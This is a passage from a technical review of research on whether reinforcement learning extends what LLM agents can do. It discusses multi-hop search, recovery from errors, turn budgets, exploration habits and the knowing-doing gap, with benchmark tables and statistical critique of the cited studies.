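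The researchers trained two versions of the model on the same 200 questions, half of each type. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on a single demonstration per question, which they built from HotPotQA's record of the relevant paragraphs. The other learned by GRPO in groups of eight attempts, with up to five searches per attempt and a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer and 0 otherwise. The test had 100 new questions of each type and 100 mathematics problems without the search tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

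| Test problems (100 of each) | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

The reinforcement-learning model also solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, on tasks that need sequential search, reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, while imitation reduced it.

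Which model does better on bridge questions depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per question, the base model was right 36.3% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model 33.5%. The two were about level at four attempts, and the trained model led by four points at 64. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. The reward measures single-attempt accuracy, which fell on bridge questions, but training also covered comparison questions, where it rose from 18.6% to 27.8% with the same five searches.

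### How strong the evidence from search is

The reinforcement-learning model and the base model differ on only six bridge questions, which split five to one. If training made no difference, each question would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so chance could easily have produced it. The nine-to-one split against the fine-tuned model is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

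Comparison questions show the same split of five gained and one lost, although Zhai and colleagues describe the gain there as small and the gain on bridge questions as substantial. Together, the two types give ten questions gained and two lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning helped with search in general, though the test was chosen after seeing the results. The matching splits also count against the claim that the benefit is specific to sequential search.

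The results for smaller interaction budgets raise the same doubt. With one search per attempt, the base model solved 67 bridge questions and the reinforcement-learning model solved 71. With five searches, they solved 77 and 81. The trained model already led by four questions with one search, and the extra searches added ten questions to each total.

One search is often enough because many bridge questions have a shortcut. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined 100 bridge questions in the ten-paragraph version of HotPotQA and judged that only 27 required both relevant paragraphs. One HotPotQA question is about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without learning anything about the reserve. Min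 and colleagues could see all ten paragraphs when they made these judgements. A searching agent can't, but it can use similar shortcuts when it writes a query.

Extra turns can also lower accuracy. The base model's single-attempt accuracy on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as $T$ grows, but it assumes that an agent makes the same choices under every budget and leaves spare turns unused. In practice, an agent may keep searching after it has the information it needs.

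The paper's confidence intervals leave the result uncertain. The interval for bridge questions gained over the base model runs from 2 to 8, which overlaps the interval for questions lost, 1 to 5. Zhai and colleagues calculated these intervals by simulating new attempts at the same 100 questions, so they don't account for chance in which questions the test contained. The results also come from a single main reinforcement learning run, and most of the trained model's lead on bridge questions appeared late. At step 850 of 1,000, it solved 78 of them, one more than the base model.

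The comparison with fine-tuning has a different weakness. Both models learned from the same 200 questions, but the fine-tuned model saw one templated demonstration of each, while the reinforcement-learning model practised on about 16,000 of its own attempts. Fine-tuning took about 12 minutes and reinforcement learning about 55 hours. More varied demonstrations might have worked better, as imitating a stronger model did in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning beat this form of imitation, but weaker evidence about imitation in general.

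### Why unlimited attempts are a poor test

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. But a language model gives some probability to nearly every short answer, including the correct one. Taken literally, the definition puts almost every problem inside every model's boundary, so training could barely expand it.

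*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in one set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts. The set had only 30 different correct answers, so much of that success could have come from guessing.

The search experiment treated a question as within a model's reach if the model answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts. A model that fails all 64 could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. The base model may therefore occasionally answer some of the five newly solved bridge questions correctly.

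Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. They tested this on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those used in training. The base model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and a version trained with GRPO solved 22.7%. At a threshold of four-fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. By this standard, reinforcement learning extends what a model can do even on single-turn mathematics, where measuring pass@k at large $k$ often leads to the opposite conclusion. The answer therefore depends partly on how reliably a model must solve a problem for it to count.

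### How the trained agent searches

To find the source of the improvement on bridge questions, Zhai and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on 200 successful attempts by the reinforcement-learning model. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning around them. They infer that training changed how the agent uses what it finds more than what it searches for. However, queries tend to repeat names from the question or a retrieved paragraph, which makes them easy to predict in any model's attempts. The paper doesn't report the same measurements for the base model's own attempts, so this difference may have little to do with training.

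In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the base model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of queries, the reinforcement-learning model 45.5 and the fine-tuned model 14.7. An agent that repeats the same searches gains little from extra attempts, which probably explains part of the fine-tuned model's low score.

In a swapping test, the researchers gave both models the searches and results from one model's successful attempts and asked them to answer from those. With the base model's searches, the base model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the reinforcement-learning model answered 11. With the reinforcement-learning model's searches, each answered 12 of 81 correctly. Differences of one or two answers are too small to show whether the improvement lies in searching or in reasoning. Both models also scored very low, even though the searches had already led to correct answers,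 probably because the test used a different prompt that left little room for reasoning.

The researchers also read the attempts at the five bridge questions that only the reinforcement-learning model solved. On all five, the base model's first search found the name it needed, but the model then rephrased the first question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The trained model made almost the same first search and copied the right name from the paragraph. Five questions are a small sample, but on them training seems to have made an existing step more reliable without adding a new kind of action. Zhai and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning expands the boundary "via reweighting".

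### Longer tasks and recovery from errors

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide broader evidence from tasks with more turns. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on four:

- FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which the agent moves towards a goal, with up to 70 turns
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, reads the test results and revises, with up to 10 turns
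- BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, with up to 24 turns
- InterCode-SQL, in which it writes database queries, with up to 10 turns

On all four, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same happened with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The choice of model may explain part of the contrast with earlier mathematics results, since ordinary reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on mathematics in Cai and colleagues' experiments. But Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in an InternVL model on FrozenLake and a Llama model on DeepCoder-MT. In some unfamiliar games, however, reinforcement learning has lowered pass@k.

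Zhu and colleagues tested whether better actions at each turn explain the trained agents' results. They collected situations from the middle of attempts, half by the base version of Qwen3-4B and half by the trained version. In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared the average quality. For FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests that the submitted program passed.

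The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones. The quality of single actions also tended to fall during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. The step score may slightly underrate the trained model, because submitting a rough program early can be a sensible way to see which tests fail. Still, a model that made better decisions everywhere should have scored higher.

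The trained model did have an advantage after mistakes. The researchers simulated mistakes by making a random move that took the FrozenLake agent further from its goal, or by having a smaller model damage a program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT cases. It also finished the task more often, with success rates of 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT.

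These errors were artificial, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as proxies for real ones. On BFCL, they instead used 191 failed tool calls from the models' own attempts. The trained model corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time, versus 27.2% for the base model. In one case, it removed an argument that the tool didn't accept, while the base model repeated the error.

Pretraining may be one reason why base models recover badly from mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns, using a list that gave a number for each word. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the more new errors the models made, even though the addition was no harder. Larger models had the same problem. The most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake,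 so a model trained to continue text tends to make one.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, which their developers trained with reinforcement learning, did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may weaken the habit of continuing the text as it stands. They also point out that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, which could also explain the result. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

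Other kinds of training can also improve recovery from mistakes. *PivotOPD* (2026) replays 72 serious mistakes in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and has different versions of Qwen3-8B continue from each one. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of replays. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own attempts, raised this to 20.3%, and a form of distillation designed around such mistakes raised it to 72.7%. These results don't show what a simple win-or-lose reward could achieve, but they do show that an untrained model's poor recovery is not a fixed limit.

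### Comparing probabilities

The reweighting view can explain the trained model's successes if they consist of actions that are also plausible under the base model. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench by measuring how unlikely each action was under the base model. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The difference of 1.95 means that a typical action by the trained model was about a seventh as likely under the base model as one of the base model's own. Over 20 actions, a factor of seven per action compounds to about $10^{17}$, so modest differences between single actions can make an entire attempt very unlikely. The $10^{17}$ figure does not measure the base model's chance of success, because many different texts can carry out the same plan.

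The researchers also compared the probabilities the two models assigned to complete attempts, including the written reasoning. For the trained model's successful attempts, its log-probability exceeded the base model's by about 228. For the base model's successful attempts, the difference was only 26. The difference was still much larger for the trained model's attempts when the researchers compared attempts of similar length. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a long sequence.

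Unless the base model's success rate was practically zero, most of the difference of 228 in log-probability must come from changes in wording and habit that success did not require. The figure therefore does not measure how far these tasks lay beyond the base model's reach. The ideal learner described earlier multiplies the probability of a successful attempt by at most one divided by the base model's success rate. If the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, that limit is a factor of 100, or an increase of 4.6 in log-probability.

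### Tight turn limits

An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes needs enough turns to do so. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models succeeded within eight attempts at different interaction budgets, and told the models how many turns they had left. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates with a quarter of the normal budget and with the full budget. BudgetMix is the researchers' alternative to standard training, which always used the full budget.

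| Task | Budget | Base model | Standard GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| BFCL | 100% | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| InterCode-SQL | 100% | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

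With the full turn budget, standard GRPO beat the base model by 7 to 20 points on all four tasks. It was still ahead on all four with half the budget, but did worse on all four with a quarter. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems are impossible to finish in so few turns, but this can't explain the reversal, because the drop was largest on DeepCoder-MT, where an agent could in principle solve any problem with its first program.

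More detailed rewards helped only in some environments. The GiGPO algorithm compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts to get a separate signal for each step. This kept the 4-billion-parameter model ahead of its base model at a quarter of the budget in FrozenLake, where situations recur often. In DeepCoder-MT, where situations rarely recur, the trained model still fell behind.

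BudgetMix changes only the algorithm's turn budget. For each training task, it randomly picks a limit from 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the full budget, and tells the model the limit. An attempt that runs out of turns before succeeding gets no reward. Under a short limit, the model can't rely on fixing mistakes later, so it earns a reward only if its early actions are good.

Averaged across the four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three-quarters and about 1.3 at the full budget. The quality of single steps also stopped declining during training. The weak early actions therefore came partly from how the researchers had set up the reward, and a fairly small change to training corrected them.

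### How small changes add up over a long task

Both the extension view and the reweighting view can be right about the same agent. If a task has 20 steps and one failed step ruins the attempt, an agent that gets each step right independently with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. The table shows how quickly this grows as $p$ rises.

| Chance of getting each step right | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 64 succeeds | A training group of 16 contains a success |
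|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.0015% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 12% | over 99% | 87% |

Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.7 to 0.9. At the level of single actions this is reweighting, since the agent already chose the right action most of the time. But given 64 attempts at the whole task, the base model would almost always fail to solve it, and the trained model would almost always solve it at least once. For anyone limited to 64 attempts, the agent can therefore do something new. The base model would need about 870 attempts for an even chance of one success, and about 10,000 to match what the trained model achieves in 64.

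The calculation also works if the agents differ only in how they recover from failed steps, which would reconcile it with the finding that the trained agents' single steps were no better on average. For example, both models might fail 40% of their steps on the first try. If the base model repairs a quarter of its failures, each step ends well with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. If the trained model repairs three-quarters, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Each repair takes an extra turn, so with a limit of 20 turns neither agent has time for repairs, and both succeed with probability $0.6^{20}$, about 0.004%. This would explain why the trained model's advantage disappears under a tight limit. For it to fall behind, its first tries must also have become worse, as they did in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues.

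Steps in real tasks are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that one error makes the next more likely, which would make long tasks even harder for a base model and recovery even more valuable. The calculation also applies to long mathematical proofs, which can fail at any step. But an agent's environment often reveals mistakes through failed tests or error messages, while a model writing a proof has to notice its mistakes itself.

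### Where the gains stop

Reward can start this process only if some early attempts succeed. If the model's chance of success at each step is 0.7, about one in 79 groups of 16 attempts contains an attempt that completes the task, which is enough for slow progress. At 0.5, only about one group in 65,000 does. A moderate weakness at each step can therefore prevent a model from learning a long task when the reward comes only at the end.

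An experiment with models pretrained from scratch fits this account. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds in which an agent combines items according to recipes, and controlled the length and quality of the plans in the pretraining data. In some conditions further training was unnecessary, in some it worked, and in others pretraining had not provided enough support for it. GRPO worked in a narrower range of conditions than on-policy distillation, especially when tasks were long and the pretraining data contained many poor plans. They attribute this to GRPO's reward, which comes only at the end and so reinforces some wrong actions along with the right ones. In distillation, an ideal teacher gives a more consistent signal at every token.

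A model may also need some experience of combining skills before reinforcement learning can extend what it can do. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports on models that could solve individual algebra problems and were then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. The models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, and not at all otherwise. Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so how much preparation a model needs probably depends on the task and the model.

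## The view that general-purpose models start with the wrong habits for interactive tasks

According to the third view, a capable model might start out too weak at single steps for reward to teach it a long task because most of its training text presents finished answers and omits the work of finding them.

A textbook problem states every quantity the reader needs and then solves for the unknown. A news article reports what the journalist learned and usually omits the calls that nobody returned. A model that learns to continue such text practises completing an answer from what is already on the page. An agent in a web shop or a code terminal often lacks a fact it needs, so it has to notice the gap, look for the fact, test and revise its guesses, and stop before its turns run out. The web does contain some records of this kind of work, such as forum threads in which someone tries one fix after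 another, but the claim is that they make up too small a share of the training text. On this view, a model needs a pattern shift, a change in how often it uses its different behaviour patterns, before reward training begins. The argument would apply even in an environment whose rules are exactly what the model expects.

### The argument from missing inductive biases

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, report on AgentFounder, an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They argue that general-purpose models lack the inductive biases that suit agents. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others before it has seen any data on the task. Without suitable biases, they say, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must teach a model to use tools and reason over many steps while also teaching it to behave as an expert would,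 and these two aims conflict during training.

Suppose a demonstration shows an expert skipping two search results and opening the third. A model that already searches well can learn from this how to judge a result, but one that doesn't must also learn how to call the search tool and read its output, and it may just memorise "open the third result". Su and colleagues add that no set of demonstrations can cover every situation an agent will meet, so training tends to teach the model to repeat particular sequences of actions. Their remedy is to teach the basic abilities earlier, by continuing pretraining on synthetic plans, tool calls and decisions.

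The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the argument. Su and colleagues start from scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Three open agents, WebSailor, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 12.0%, 26.4% and 30.0%, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Su and colleagues suggest that the open agents fell short because they were built on general-purpose models. But GLM-4.5's mid-training already included synthetic agent trajectories, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The report's own baseline also counts against the explanation. An ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 28.6% after fine-tuning on one of the team's datasets, more than twice the score of the 72-billion-parameter WebSailor. Better fine-tuning data can therefore close much of the gap between open agents without changing the base model.

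Su and colleagues measured the supposed conflict only indirectly. They fine-tuned an ordinary base model and several versions with extra agent pretraining on the same demonstrations. The final loss was 0.8656 for the ordinary model and 0.7953 for the best of the others, so the average demonstration token was about 7% more probable under the second model. However, the extra pretraining contained similar text, including discarded trajectories from earlier training, which would have made the demonstrations easier to predict whether or not the two aims conflict. A direct test would compare learning the two together with learning them one after the other, using the same data. The models with extra pretraining also scored higher as agents, but all these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what reinforcement learning could have achieved from the ordinary base model.

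### The same arithmetic with and without the facts

If general-purpose models are poor at gathering information, they should do much worse on a problem when they must find the facts themselves. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The researchers split each problem into a question and its premises, used a language model to turn each premise into a document such as a shop receipt, and put the documents for thousands of problems into one database. The agent saw only the question and had a search tool that returned five documents at a time. The average problem required 4.4 documents. The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when the right documents were in its prompt, so the arithmetic was easy.

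| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem | Found every needed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

GPT-5 scored about 33 percentage points lower than it did with all the facts in the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 80 points lower. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one tool call per problem, so it must have answered some problems without searching, as the diagnosis predicts.

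Some of the loss has other causes. The researchers removed the main character's name from 30% of the documents to make searching harder, and no model solved 12% of the problems. When the researchers told three open models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy was more closely related to how often an agent returned to a topic after searching for something else. The researchers therefore added a "revisit" tool, which was identical to the ordinary search tool except for an instruction to use it for returning to earlier queries. Additional tools of this kind usually raised accuracy, but so did a prompt telling the model to think more. If changing the prompt can bring out better searching, the base model already has the behaviour to some extent, and reward could make it more common.

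### Reasoning in place of feedback

The two best models in that experiment, o3 and GPT-5, are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They also searched the most. An earlier study had found that reasoning models tend to think when they should be acting. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined about 3,900 attempts by 19 models at SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects. They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback. It took three forms:

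- writing ever longer plans without carrying them out
- issuing several dependent commands at once, without waiting for the result of the first
- ending the task because the model has reasoned that it is finished, without checking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without seeing whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. The score also helped choose between attempts by the same model. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs with one attempt each. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%.

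Several results in the paper suggest that the amount of reasoning is not the cause of overthinking. o1 scored 2.77 at its low reasoning setting and 2.43 at its high one, so it overthought slightly less when it reasoned more. The full-size DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which is not one. Smaller models scored worse whether or not they were reasoning models, perhaps because an agent is more likely to fall back on planning or give up when its commands keep failing.

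The interface had a much larger effect. When o1 called tools through its built-in function-calling format, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues note that function calling helped o1 much less on another test, where its score rose from 36% to 41%. Even so, o1's overthinking was at least partly a product of the experimental set-up, since changing the format cut it by more than half.

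*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary and five reasoning models and found a more specific fault. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right on 94% of plan-writing tasks, against 20% for GPT-4o. But on a test of calling tools with the correct parameters, it scored 16% and GPT-4o scored 89%. DeepSeek-R1 tended to invent the tool's result when it had no real one. Reasoning models need not have this fault, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same test with its reasoning mode on.

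Newer results mostly weaken the case against reasoning. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, varied the reasoning effort of Kimi-K3, a 2026 model, on four agent benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, and did not measurably improve at maximum effort. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, deleting all of the model's reasoning as it worked cut its success rate from 89% to 73%. Turning reasoning off also made the agent less direct on two of the four benchmarks, where it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls as it did at low effort.

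Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 in several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of the agent's visible output devoted to recovering from problems differed by about 20 percentage points between harnesses. Three harnesses started tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. A researcher who saw only the agent's attempts might mistake these retries for a habit of the model.

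Reasoning may still interfere with precise movement. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) studies agents that use images to move and act in a physical or simulated space. It reports that reasoning modes in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 improved planning overall but lowered success on alignment and navigation.

### Settling too early on a good option

The evidence that models explore too little has held up better. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this with multi-armed bandits, a standard test of exploration. For example, an agent is shown ten coloured buttons. Each gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Pressing the best button found so far is usually a safe choice, but the agent can learn about the others only by trying them.

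Schmied and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When given ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When the models had to choose without writing any reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of the buttons. The researchers call this lack of exploration greediness.

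They also found a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history. When the history repeated one button press up to 100 times, the smallest model chose that button as much as 96% of the time, even when another had given a higher reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. It was greedy instead, so scale greatly reduced the frequency bias but not the greediness.

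Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which weakened both habits but did not remove them. Both models' reward came closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. In the smallest model, the share of buttons tried rose by 12 percentage points after an initial fall. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, this model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong when there were many repetitions.

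Direct encouragement to explore helped more. A bonus of 1 during training for each button not yet tried in that episode raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. A rule that made the agent try every button once at the start helped most. With this rule, the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, without any training. The models could therefore use information well once they had it but did not collect enough of it. This supports the view that the models start with a habit poorly suited to interactive tasks, but it also shows that a small change to the reward or the procedure can correct much of it without further pretraining.

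Gemma 2 models are small and old by current standards, but *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in GPT-5. Its three search tasks contain decoys that look promising early on. The agent had to find the highest point on a hidden curve, the most valuable node in a tree, or the assignment of true-or-false variables that satisfies the most hidden conditions. The table gives the best result as a fraction of the maximum.

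| Task | GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | Simple search algorithm, 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hidden conditions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Splitting the queries into four separate runs cannot help an ideal searcher, because one long run could make all the same queries. GPT-5's large improvement on the tree task therefore suggests that it committed to a poor branch and stayed there. Its minimal reasoning setting may have held it back, but GPT-5 mini scored lower on the hidden curve with medium reasoning (0.58) than with minimal reasoning (0.77). The decoys make early commitment unusually harmful, so the scores may exaggerate how much the habit matters in ordinary tasks. Scores also depend on how the history is presented. Periodic summaries that pointed out unexplored regions raised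 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the curve from 0.33 to 0.62.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzes 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long interactive tasks. In 38 of them the agent explored too little, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite clear error messages. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't show how common these habits are overall. Developers have since released several stronger models, and these habits may be weaker in those.

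### The gap between knowing and doing

A greedy agent might simply not know a better strategy. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to work out the UCB algorithm's scores before each press. UCB adds a bonus to each button's average reward $\bar r_a$, and the bonus shrinks as the number of presses $n_a$ grows. In the version used in the paper's worked examples, the score is

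$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{1/n_a}.$$

Under UCB, a button that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04, while one that gave a reward of 0.45 on its only press scores 1.45 and is the better choice. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

The model correctly calculated which button was right 87% of the time. In those cases, it still chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one only 21%. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The paper's introduction gives the 58% figure as 64%.

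This gap and the greediness described above are largely the same fault. The researchers define the greedy choice as the button with the highest UCB score among those already tried, so it can differ from the right choice only when the right choice is a button the model has never pressed. Every greedy error was therefore a failure to try a new button. The experiment also shows that the model often failed to explore even when it had calculated that it should.

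Schmied and colleagues state that reinforcement learning narrows the gap, but they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model and used reinforcement learning only on the smaller ones. *PaperGuide* (2026) provides a rough before-and-after comparison, using a similar test with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, an agent trained to read scientific papers acted on it 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both figures are low, since a random choice would be right a third of the time. Both models also reasoned correctly on fewer than one step in five.

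*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when following it step by step. Running the algorithm as code solves that problem, but it would not have helped Gemma 2, which usually did the calculation correctly and then did not use the result.

Studies have found similar gaps in other settings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in text-based grid worlds. The agents often represented the current state and the value of each action more reliably than their behaviour reflected. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds such a gap in decisions about when to call a tool. It is less clear how much these gaps reduce performance. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that measuring the loss requires comparing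 the agent with an ideal player that has only the information available to the agent, a comparison earlier studies lacked.

Reasoning can almost close the gap between what models judge and what they do in some cases. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task needs a tool with what they then do. On tasks that all required external tools, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

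### Tracing a habit to its source

None of this shows that the habits come from pretraining. Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from pretraining, because systems trained by imitation show a similar tendency to copy earlier actions. This is plausible, since a pattern that has already repeated many times in a text is likely to repeat again. But all their models had also been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to users' requests, typically with examples that pair one request with one complete answer. These examples could also teach the model to answer without looking anything up. Reasoning training on mathematics problems could have a similar effect, because the prompt already contains everything the model needs.

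Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reasoning training. A habit that comes from pretraining should already be present at the first stage, so if it appears only later, the training in between is the more likely cause. Models with only pretraining often follow instructions poorly, which makes their failures hard to interpret. The frequency-bias test largely avoids this problem, because researchers can read the probability of each button directly from the model after a fixed history. Schmied and colleagues used the test only on instruction-tuned models.

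Such a comparison would show when a habit appears, but not which data caused it. To identify the cause, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, as Zhao and colleagues did with solution formats, and then give them the same later training. They could pretrain one model on many records of searches and failed attempts, and another on an equal amount of ordinary text. If the first model searched more and gave up less easily, the pretraining data would be at least partly responsible.

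For tool use, the Qwen3-235B results suggest that the stages after pretraining matter. The two versions share the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from later training or from the chance to reason before acting. Pretraining may still have created the tendency that reasoning then corrected. The right remedy depends on where the habit came from. Su and colleagues continued pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of agent data and related text, which would be a compute-heavy way to correct a habit if it came from a much smaller set of instruction-tuning examples.

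## Can reinforcement learning overturn a prior that the environment contradicts?

A habit such as answering without searching hurts an agent in most interactive tasks. Other parts of the prior are usually right and fail only in particular environments. For example, a coding agent may call a library function the way thousands of web pages do and get an error because the newest version takes different arguments. The error could also come from a typo, so the agent has to decide how many failures it takes to abandon what it learned. Reinforcement learning could raise that number, because familiar actions earn most of the rewards, or lower it, because abandoning them at the right moment earns rewards too.

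This question is hard to study in large pretrained models because nobody knows exactly how strong their priors are or when an ideal agent would abandon them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a small world and pretrained their own models on it.

### The key and the hammer

The agent is in a room where an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. The agent can pick up a tool, use it and leave, and it earns a reward of 1 if it gets out within a limited number of moves. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time and the hammer never does, while a changed chest never opens with the key and always opens with the hammer. Every failure produces the same word, "nothing", so the agent can't tell whether it was unlucky or the chest has changed. The hammer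 is the usual tool for some other obstacle, so it is an odd choice here only because the agent has learned to associate chests with keys.
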